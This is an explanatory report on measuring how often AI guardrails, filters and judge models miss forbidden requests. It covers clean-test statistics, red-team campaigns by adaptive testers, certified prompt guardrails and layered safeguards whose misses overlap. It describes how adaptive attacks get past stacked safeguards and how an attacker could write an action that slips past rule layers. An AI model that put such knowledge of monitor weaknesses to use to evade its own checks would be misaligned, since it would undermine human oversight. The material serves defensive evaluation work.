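The insurer's 400 cases show how the filter handles requests like those customers have already made. An adaptive tester sees what the filter blocks and changes approach, as a professional fraudster would. Kang and colleagues compared 19 guardrails and found that all of them, including those that did best on ordinary cases, remained vulnerable to inputs that software had optimised against them.

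The insurer gives two testers, one of them an experienced fraud investigator, 40 hours each on a copy of the product with fictitious customers. Before they start, it writes down ten goals, such as getting a date of loss changed without evidence, with a definition of success and a maximum number of attempts for each. The testers log every attempt and the time to the first success on each goal. If they achieve six of the ten, typically after about three hours, the insurer can estimate how much effort an attack would take a fraudster, which it can't do from the fixed test. It can repeat the exercise on a new version of the filter and compare the results if the goals, the limits and the testers' skill stay much the same.

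The insurer shouldn't add these successes to its 60 misses. The testers kept the approaches that worked, so including their successes would raise the miss rate without revealing anything about ordinary customers. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people often use this kind of testing to show that a failure can happen, not how often it does. A tester may also find nothing in 40 hours even though the guardrail has failures.

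A tester may also discover a kind of request that the 400 cases lack. The insurer can then search its traffic for real examples and add them to the next test. Once its engineers have used a case to improve the filter, the insurer needs to move that case to the development set and replace it in the sealed set with a new one. Otherwise the filter's score will rise with every round of testing, partly because the engineers have tuned it to the test cases.

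## How much a clean test result proves

Because its filter misses 15% of forbidden requests, the insurer looks for a replacement. At a sales meeting, a vendor types ten forbidden requests into its own filter, which blocks them all. If that filter also missed 15%, and the ten requests were independent of one another, it would still block all ten with probability

0.85¹⁰ = 0.197

The filter that the insurer wants to replace would therefore pass the same demonstration about one time in five. If three vendors each brought a filter that misses 15%, the chance of at least one perfect demonstration would be 48%. The real chance is higher, because vendors can rehearse and choose requests they know their filters block.

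### The largest miss rate that a clean result allows

A clean result can't establish a filter's miss rate, but it can rule out high ones. A filter with miss rate p blocks n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a filter misses nothing in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. A filter with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. For quick estimates, testers use 3/n, known as the rule of three. This approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

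| Clean cases | Upper bound | 3/n | Insurer's monthly misses at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 129 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 24 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

Medicine has used this rule for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff apply it, as regulators require, to side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and 300 clean cases are then consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.5%.

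The insurer can also turn the formula round to find how many cases it needs:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence takes 59 test cases without a miss, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299. If the guardrail misses one of 300 requests, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.6%, so a tester who dismisses a single miss as a fluke discards a lot of information.

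The textbook margin of error is useless after a clean test because it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured miss rate and n is the number of test cases, so it shrinks to zero when there are no misses. Another common method, the bootstrap, resamples the test's own results, so after a clean test every resample also has no misses. For small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations of small yes-or-no tests in which Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time and basic bootstrap intervals 82.5%.

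### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound shows which miss rates are hard to reconcile with the test. The insurer also wants to know how much more to trust the filter after a clean result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) answers this for tests of AI models, and the arithmetic is the same for a filter.

Suppose the filter misses either 1% of forbidden requests, which the insurer considers too many, or 0.5%, which it would accept. A filter that misses 1% has a 25% chance of blocking 138 forbidden requests in a row, and one that misses 0.5% has a 50% chance. The clean result is twice as likely from the better filter, so it halves the odds that the insurer has the worse one. If the insurer began with even odds, it should now put the chance that it has the worse filter at one in three. The chances of blocking 458 in a row are 1% and 10%,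 so a clean result of that length would cut the even odds tenfold and leave a one in eleven chance that the insurer has the worse filter.

The general formula is

new odds = old odds × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Here p is the unacceptable rate, and r is the acceptable rate divided by p. In this example, r is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is the term in square brackets raised to the power n.

If both rates are ten times lower, 0.1% and 0.05%, the two filters would pass 138 cases cleanly 87% and 93% of the time. Both nearly always pass, so a pass barely helps to tell them apart. The number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/p, as these figures from Kaur show:

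| What a clean result achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the worse rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Puts the 95% upper bound below p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A clean result on 100,000 cases can't even halve the odds that a system fails at an unacceptable rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

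The result in the second row of the table can seem stronger than it is. With 300 clean cases, the insurer can rule out a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence. But the result shifts the odds in favour of a 0.5% miss rate over a 1% rate only 4.5-fold, because a filter with a 0.5% miss rate would have had just a 22% chance of a clean result. The size of the shift also depends on which rates are compared. If the insurer would accept only a 0.1% miss rate, the same 300 cases shift the odds in favour of 0.1% over 1% about 15-fold. The insurer should therefore choose both rates before the test.

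The size of the shift the insurer needs depends on the relative cost of two mistakes, launching with the worse filter and delaying unnecessarily. Under Kaur's rule, the likelihood ratio must be no higher than 1 ÷ (L × old odds), where L is the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second. If L is 10 and the old odds are even, the insurer needs a tenfold shift, or 458 clean cases.

Choosing between two filters takes far more cases than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a filter that misses 1% and one that misses 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 cases for each.

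### A clean result against a single failure

People often assume that one failure always outweighs any number of successes. Kaur shows that above a certain rate, a clean result is the stronger evidence of the two. The crossing point is

crossing rate ≈ ln(1/r) ÷ (2n(1 − r))

For a test of 520 cases with r at 0.5, the crossing point is about 0.13%. If the insurer is comparing miss rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, just above that point, a clean result would cut the odds that the filter is the worse one by a factor of 1.7, while a single miss would raise them by a factor of only 1.2. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result would cut the odds by a factor of 1.3 and a single miss would raise them by a factor of 1.5.

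One of Kaur's examples is easy to misread. It compares a filter that misses 1% of cases with one that misses 0.5%. On a logarithmic scale, a clean result on 520 cases carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one miss, but both results favour the better filter. The worse filter should miss about five of the 520 and the better one two or three, so a single miss is fewer than expected from either. In a test of this size, if the better filter misses half as often, a single miss favours the worse filter but carries less evidence than a clean result only when the worse filter's miss rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

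A reproducible failure does settle one matter that no clean result can. It proves that the filter can fail.

The same formula applies to adaptive testers, except that Kaur counts a whole campaign as a single trial, however many attempts it contains, because each attempt depends on the last. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unacceptable filters and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the filter is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine, far more than a single test case could achieve. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable filters, its failure would cut those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

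These percentages are illustrative, and a deployer would have to estimate its own. The insurer could start by giving its two testers a filter it knows to be weak. If they can't get past that one, their failure to get past the new filter is very weak evidence that it works.

### When 300 cases are worth fewer

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, the filter's miss rate is fixed, and the test cases resemble real use. Each assumption can fail in practice.

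Suppose a tester takes ten forbidden requests and writes 30 versions of each. If the filter treats all versions of a request alike, the 300 cases contain only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 25.9% instead of 1%. Usually the versions are partly alike. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if versions of the same request are no more alike than unrelated requests, and 1 if the filter always treats them identically. For groups of m cases, the effective number of cases is

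effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| ρ | Effective number of cases | Upper bound after 300 clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | 36 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 25.9% |

The bounds in the last column come from a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own miss rate. Kaur recommends a model of this kind over putting the effective number into the simple formula, which gives only a rough approximation. At a ρ of 0.25, for example, the formula gives about 8%, while the model gives 3.9%.

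Writing more versions of the same request soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number of cases per group can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.25, even a thousand versions of a request count as no more than four cases.

Nobody can know ρ for a particular filter without measuring it, and published values vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, so the answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error*, models rated the same item ten times. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

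Neither of those was a safety test. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It tested 20 models on requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, using a set of five paraphrases for each. On average, all five answers were safe in 53% of the sets, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the rest were mixed. The result for one paraphrase was therefore a good but imperfect guide to the others.

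*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested how six guard models respond to paraphrases. Paraphrasing flipped between 36% and 75% of their confident "unsafe" verdicts, but fewer than 1% of their confident "safe" verdicts. Testing paraphrases of a request that a filter blocks may therefore show whether rewording gets it through. However, if a filter confidently passes a forbidden request, it will probably pass most rewordings too, and a test built from other requests would not reveal the problem.

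Some requests get through more easily than others, which complicates the assumption of a fixed miss rate. If the tester draws the cases at random, the bound still holds, but only for the average miss rate. If 30 of the insurer's 300 clean cases were in Spanish, the filter could still miss up to 9.5% of Spanish requests.

The result for a single prompt can also vary from run to run. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts through a small language model five times each, and 4,923 of them produced no unsafe answer. In a separate test with 150 runs per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 prompts (16%) produced at least one. The overall rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate but not to show that any one prompt was safe, since five clean runs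 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Some of the later failures may not be real, because the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers, and 150 runs gave it more chances to mislabel a safe answer as unsafe.

A tester with a limited budget should therefore use new cases to estimate the miss rate, and repeated runs to check requests that would be especially harmful if missed. Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a program to predict which clean prompts would fail later. The tenth of prompts it ranked riskiest contained a quarter of the hidden failures.

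A clean test result on one population of requests sets no limit on the miss rate in a different one. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

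Even a representative test can miss failures that appear at scale. A filter that misses 0.1% of forbidden requests has a 74% chance of blocking all 300 in a test, but it would almost certainly let at least one through over the insurer's 6,000 forbidden requests a year. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't done so, and extrapolating from the queries most likely to do so. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

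A filter's scores might provide a similar warning. If the threshold is 0.5, a filter that scored all 300 forbidden requests above 0.9 is more reassuring than one that scored many of them at 0.52, even though both filters blocked every request.

### Choosing a guardrail with a certificate

A deployer can build an upper bound on the miss rate into the choice of guardrail. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* does this for general-purpose language models whose system prompt tells them to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. Many of these models return no score, so the deployer has no threshold to adjust and can only change the prompt. The method searches for a prompt that allows as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the miss rate below a chosen target.

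The simpler of its two versions works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled cases at random, with a fifth for writing prompts, three-fifths for certification and a fifth for a final check.
2. Have a program write 20 candidate prompts, using only the first part.
3. Run every candidate on the certification cases and calculate an upper bound on its miss rate.
4. Discard any candidate whose bound is above the target.
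5. Choose the remaining candidate that allows the most harmless requests, or return nothing if none remains.

The result is a finite-sample certificate, meaning it holds whatever the sample size. It guarantees at least a 90% chance, over the random draw of certification cases, that the chosen prompt's true miss rate is within the target.

One of 20 candidates may do well by luck, just as one of several vendors' demonstrations may. The method therefore divides the permitted 10% chance of error among the 20, leaving each with 0.5%. One of the datasets has 149 attacks for certification. With a target miss rate of 10%, a prompt tested alone could miss nine of them and still qualify, but one of 20 candidates can miss only five, or 3.4%.

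The second version rewrites its prompts in response to their certification results. Normally this would tune the prompts to the test and invalidate the bound. To prevent that, the search has no access to the certification cases and receives only a restricted report on each prompt. The program calculates a bound from the training cases, then checks it against the certification cases. If the bound holds, the program reports only that it held. If it doesn't, the search receives a rounded figure, and the failure uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search stops when the allowance runs out.

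Both versions were tested on 12 combinations of model, dataset and target for detecting prompt injections. The simpler version found no certifiable prompt for four of them, while the second found one for all 12. Every certified prompt met its target on the final check. However, a stricter target could block more harmless inputs. With one model and dataset, the second version allowed 86% of harmless inputs at a 30% target but only 58% at a 10% target.

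The researchers also split one dataset 50 different ways. With a 20% target, the method certified a prompt in 49 of the splits, and each certified prompt met the target. This supports the mathematics, but every split came from the same collection, so the test can't show what would happen if the inputs changed.

The certificate explicitly excludes changed inputs, because it assumes that future cases come from the same population as the certification cases. A new mix of attacks, a new group of users or a new version of the underlying model can invalidate it. It also excludes adaptive adversaries, because they choose inputs in response to earlier verdicts rather than drawing them at random from a fixed population.

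The researchers tested repeated attempts, using 30 attacks with up to 100 variants of each. Two prompts from ordinary optimisers, which aim for the best average accuracy, eventually let through at least one variant of about 80% of the attacks. A prompt certified at 10% did so for no more than 7% of them. This is encouraging, but 7% of 30 is only two attacks, and the 95% upper bound on the true rate is close to 20%.

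For agents that take many steps, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) offers a similar certificate. To keep the chance of an unsafe episode below 5% over ten steps, it limits the miss rate at each step to 0.5%. A deployer with whole episodes to calibrate on can bound the chance of an unsafe episode directly, without the stricter per-step limit. Both forms again assume that the calibration cases resemble those the agent will meet.

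### What a tester may write

Suppose the vendor's filter blocks 300 forbidden requests drawn from the insurer's own traffic. What the executive believes about that result will depend on how the tester reports it. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Testers should answer the same questions about a filter in their reports.

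A test report should state what it counts as a case, such as a prompt or a single response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report didn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts were risky but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

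| The data support | The data do not support |
|---|---|
| "The filter, at version 4.2 and a threshold of 0.5, blocked all 300 forbidden requests in one run each." | "The filter blocks all forbidden requests." |
| "If the cases are independent and represent our traffic, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1.0%." | "The miss rate is zero", or "There is a 95% chance that the miss rate is below 1%." |
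| "The 300 cases are versions of ten requests. We have not measured how alike the filter's verdicts on them are, so the bound could be as high as 26%." | "We tested 300 cases, so the miss rate is below 1%." |
| "It blocked all 30 Spanish requests, which allows a miss rate of up to 9.5% in Spanish." | "It works as well in Spanish as in English." |
| "Two testers spent 40 hours each and achieved none of their ten goals." | "Attackers cannot get past the filter." |

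The "95% chance" claim in the second row is a common mistake. The 95% is how often the method's bound would hold over many repeated tests. To give the probability that this particular filter misses less than 1%, the insurer would also have to state how likely it thought that was before the test, as it did when it started from even odds.

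## Testing several safeguards together

The insurer could keep its filter, which misses 15% of forbidden requests, and add a judge. The judge is a general-purpose language model that compares each conversation with the insurer's rulebook and outputs "block" or "allow". On the same 400 forbidden test requests, it misses 80, or 20%. Replacing the filter with the judge would therefore let more of these requests through, but using both could work well if the judge catches the requests that the filter misses.

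### The multiplication argument

If the judge misses 20% of the 15% of forbidden requests that get past the filter, the joint miss rate is

0.15 × 0.20 = 3%

The insurer would then miss 15 forbidden requests a month, compared with 75 with the filter alone. Each further layer shrinks the product. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which it falls to one in ten billion. The paper calls this strategy defence in depth and notes that OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work. The strategy is usually illustrated with the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

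The example explicitly assumes that the layers fail independently. For the insurer, this would mean that the judge misses 20% of the requests that get past the filter, the same share as for forbidden requests in general. The insurer knows only the general figure, which is based mostly on the 340 requests that the filter blocks. The judge's verdicts on those requests don't affect what gets through.

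### Counting the requests that both layers miss

To check the assumption, the insurer compares the two layers' verdicts on each of the 400 forbidden requests.

| | Judge blocks | Judge misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 296 | 44 | 340 |
| Filter misses | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

36 requests get past both layers, so the joint miss rate is 9%, three times the prediction. The 95% interval is 6.6% to 12.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The judge catches 80% of all forbidden requests but only 40% (24 of 60) of those the filter misses. Adding the judge would therefore cut the insurer's misses from 75 a month to 45, rather than to the predicted 15. A team that had multiplied the two miss rates would have a trust gap of 6 points, even if it knew each layer's rate exactly.

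False alarms combine differently because either layer can block a conversation by itself. Suppose that out of 1,000 permissible conversations, the filter blocks 10 and the judge blocks 20, including four that both block. Together they block 26. For the insurer, adding the judge means about 1,590 more permissible conversations blocked each month, or 53 for each additional forbidden request it stops.

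The correlation between the layers' misses, written φ, measures how far they overlap:

φ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates. For the insurer, φ is 0.06 ÷ 0.143, or about 0.42. Independent layers have a φ of 0. φ can reach 1 only if both layers miss equally often. For these two layers the maximum is 0.84, which they would reach if the judge missed all 60 requests that the filter misses.

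A correlation doesn't tell the insurer how many layers' worth of protection it has. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, proposes a measure that does, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers, all with the same miss rate g, would produce the measured joint miss rate:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

The rate g is the geometric mean of the layers' actual miss rates, which for the insurer is √(0.15 × 0.20), or 17.3%. The result is ln 0.09 ÷ ln 0.173 = 1.37. If the layers were independent, it would be 2. If the judge caught nothing that the filter misses, the joint miss rate would be 15% and the result would be 1.08, which Yang calls the floor. The floor is above 1 because the filter's miss rate is lower than g.

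The measure describes only how much the layers' misses overlap, so two independent layers that each miss 90% of forbidden requests still count as 2, even though together they let 81% through.

### Why separate layers miss the same requests

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the answer most versions gave. That answer would be wrong only if most versions failed at once, which should almost never happen if they failed independently.

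In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were very reliable individually, failing on an average of about 700 inputs each, and six never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

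The programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they had no contact with each other. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. One explanation Knight and Leveson propose is that some parts of any problem are harder for everyone. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they explain that versions with apparently unrelated faults also failed on the same inputs. They add that a later study led by NASA reached the same conclusion about independence.

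Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, prove that differences in difficulty are enough to cause this. Versions drawn at random from a population of programmers fail independently only if every input is equally likely to defeat a version. Their illustration uses two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability

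0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26

Multiplying the coins' overall rates of tails gives a predicted probability of 0.25 that both land tails. Although neither coin affects the other, they land tails together more often than that because the same condition makes tails more likely for both.

The insurer's result could have the same cause. Suppose a fifth of forbidden requests are hard to recognise, perhaps because they are polite, long or in Spanish, and that within each group the two layers fail independently:

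| | Share of forbidden requests | Filter misses | Judge misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 80% | 3% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Hard requests | 20% | 63% | 70% | 44.1% |
| All requests | 100% | 15% | 20% | 9% |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate within each group, but not for all requests combined. A joint miss rate of 9% therefore doesn't prove that the filter and the judge share training data or a design flaw. The table also suggests looking for a new layer that easily catches the requests that are hard for the filter. With such a layer, the joint miss rate could fall below 3%.

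Overlapping layers can still be useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. More than one of the 48 versions failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 predicted. Yet groups of three versions that voted failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single versions. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The insurer's judge and action rules similarly depend on its rulebook, so an unclear rule could make several layers fail at once, and rewriting that rule may do more good than buying another layer.

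### Combining rules with language models

Yang measured joint misses for safeguards that check AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before they take effect. The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a safeguard should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four layers were language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

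| Stack | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.32 |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | 2.06 |

A buyer who compared only the separate miss rates would choose the two judges, which together let through four times as many dangerous actions as the rules with one judge. The other combinations followed the same pattern. A likely reason is that rules and judges tend to miss different actions. A rule layer misses a dangerous command if nobody wrote a pattern for it, and whether someone did has little to do with how hard the command is for a language model to understand.

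Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the other four gave the equivalent of 1.31 to 1.43 layers, about the same as pairs of Anthropic models. Studies of judges in other tasks found similar problems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the judges' shared errors.

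Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud computing, the rule layer caught 19 more dangerous actions, and its miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%. Every stack of three judges had already caught all 19, so the improved rules didn't change which actions those stacks let through. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the upgrade cut misses by a quarter, even though it changed nothing for a customer who already had the judges. This was a single pack, so other rules might do better.

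### What counts as a catch

Yang's judges could also answer "review", which refers the action to a person. The OpenAI judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, making it the most accurate of the four judges, but an unexceptional 9.8% if referrals count as misses.

Switching between the two counts reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and the count that treated referrals as catches favoured this judge each time. For example, the judge seemed to add 21 catches to those of the three Anthropic judges, but eight were referrals. It also seemed to overlap less with the other judges than they did with one another, but much of that advantage disappeared when referrals were not counted as catches.

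The right count depends on what happens after a referral, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. If the insurer's judge can refer a claim to staff, the insurer should count the referral as a catch only if the change waits until staff decide, and it should also test their decisions. Until it has tested them, it should report both figures.

Under the stricter count, which treats referrals as misses, all four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 layers. Yang also tested adding a fourth layer to four stacks of three judges each. A fourth judge caught 0 to 13 of the actions that each stack had let through, while the rule layer caught 17 to 28. Even a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, caught two or three.

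### How far the rule layer's result extends

The rules may perform worse in another company's product than in these tests. Yang developed both the rule layer and the system that produced the test actions. Developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of actions and added rules after seeing failures in another. The rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of those two collections, but 52.9% in the third, which covered cloud systems and other areas that the standard rules were not written for. Even if two layers' misses are independent, a layer that misses half of all dangerous actions will let through about half of those the other layer misses.

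The rules and the judges may not miss cases independently. Yang detected no correlation between their misses, but seven shared misses are too few to rule one out, and a formal test did not establish independence. On another research team's set of risky code, every layer missed most cases, and the misses of paired rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

Nobody in the study adapted their actions to the safeguards, so the 1.3% joint miss rate, like a single filter's miss rate, is not an upper limit on how often a determined attacker would succeed. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then concentrate on getting it past the judge. For the insurer, rules are still a promising second layer against ordinary misuse.

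### When the layers affect one another

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used adaptive attacks to try to elicit responses to 100 harmful requests. The study, published in August 2026 and since revised, covers seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023: a guard model, two classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, two statistical checks on a prompt's wording, an extra system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares the model's replies to slightly altered copies of a prompt.

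When the attacks targeted each safeguard separately, the same requests tended to succeed against different safeguards. Leaving out the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this overlap seems to reflect how easily each request succeeds against the model itself, so it isn't strong evidence that the safeguards share a weakness. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards, successes in pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that level. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation between safeguards by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

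Most of the overlap therefore arose because some requests were easier to achieve than others, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The study can't show that a shared mechanism caused the rest. Yang reached a similar conclusion about the judges, finding that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of their excess shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it. Neither study shows that shared mechanisms are harmless, so a deployer still has a reason to prefer layers that work differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't test whether a rule layer would have overlapped less, because the only safeguard in their stack that didn't use a model blocked almost nothing.

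All the safeguards also received the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards had a perfect correlation of 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so both let through whatever the unprotected model would have answered. That correlation could be mistaken for proof of a common flaw. On a second model, Llama-2-7b, one classifier blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, which could be mistaken for strong protection. It provided hardly any, because almost none of the blocked prompts would have produced a harmful answer anyway. Testers can easily avoid both mistakes by also running the unprotected model on the same prompts.

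The researchers then attacked whole stacks. For a stack of six safeguards without the guard model, they had estimated the result by counting the requests that succeeded against every member separately. This estimate already allows for overlap, unlike simple multiplication, but it was still too optimistic:

| | Estimated from separate tests | Measured on the whole stack | Best or worst single member |
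|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded (six safeguards) | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% (lowest) |
| Harmless requests refused (seven safeguards) | 60% | 83% | 39% (highest) |

With all six safeguards together, the share of harmful requests that got through was 7.4 percentage points lower than with the best one alone. That is less than half the improvement suggested by testing each one separately. None of the four pairs tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone. With the guard model included, the full stack let through 2.3% of harmful requests, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

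The stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards alter what the main model receives, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. They can also change the input to later layers. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so the refusal rate should be lower on ordinary traffic. But the insurer couldn't have predicted the 23 extra refusals from its table of separate verdicts, or from any table like it.

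Even the guard model's strong result depended on the attack. It let through 3% of harmful requests under one automated attack and 19% under another that made about a thirtieth as many attempts. Both main models are old and small, and the tests used single messages instead of conversations, so the exact percentages may not apply to a current product. More generally, the results show that a stack of safeguards needs to be tested as a whole, against more than one kind of attack.

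### Choosing the next layer

The insurer should therefore run every existing and proposed layer on the same cases. In normal operation, a request that the filter blocks never reaches the judge, so the logs would contain the judge's verdicts only on what the filter allowed. On a test copy of the product, the insurer sets each layer to run without blocking anything. For every case, it stores each layer's verdict, any referral to staff, and the main model's reply without guardrails. It also records which model version produced each verdict, because one of Yang's judges partly ran on a version that Yang hadn't requested.

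The insurer can then compare possible additions by what each one catches that the filter misses. Suppose it considers the judge, a second filter from another vendor, and an action rule that blocks changes to a date of loss unless the claim has a supporting document.

| Addition | Miss rate alone | Catches among the filter's 60 misses | Joint miss rate | Misses a month | Extra wrongful blocks a month |
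|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 20% | 24 | 9% | 45 | 1,590 |
| Another vendor's filter | 12% | 15 | 11.3% | 56 | 500 |
| Rule on dates of loss | 62.5% | 36 | 6% | 30 | 800 |

The rule is the best addition here, even though it has by far the highest miss rate of the three. It misses requests for other customers' records and most invented losses, but it can catch attempts to change the facts of a claim, which make up most of the current filter's misses. The other vendor's filter would add the least protection, despite having the lowest miss rate.

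These comparisons are rough because they rest on only 60 missed requests. The 95% interval is 29% to 53% for the judge's share of them and 16% to 37% for the other filter's, so the insurer can't yet be sure which would add more. It should collect more requests that its current filter misses before it pays for either. The problem gets worse as a stack improves, because fewer misses remain to test on. All five of Yang's layers together missed only two of 560 dangerous actions, too few to tell much about what a sixth would add.

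The insurer should make the same calculation for the layers it already has, by removing each one in turn from the recorded verdicts and counting what would then get through. A layer that catches nothing the others miss may still be worth keeping as a backup in case another fails to run. Otherwise it only adds cost and false alarms, and it may make the team feel safer than it is.

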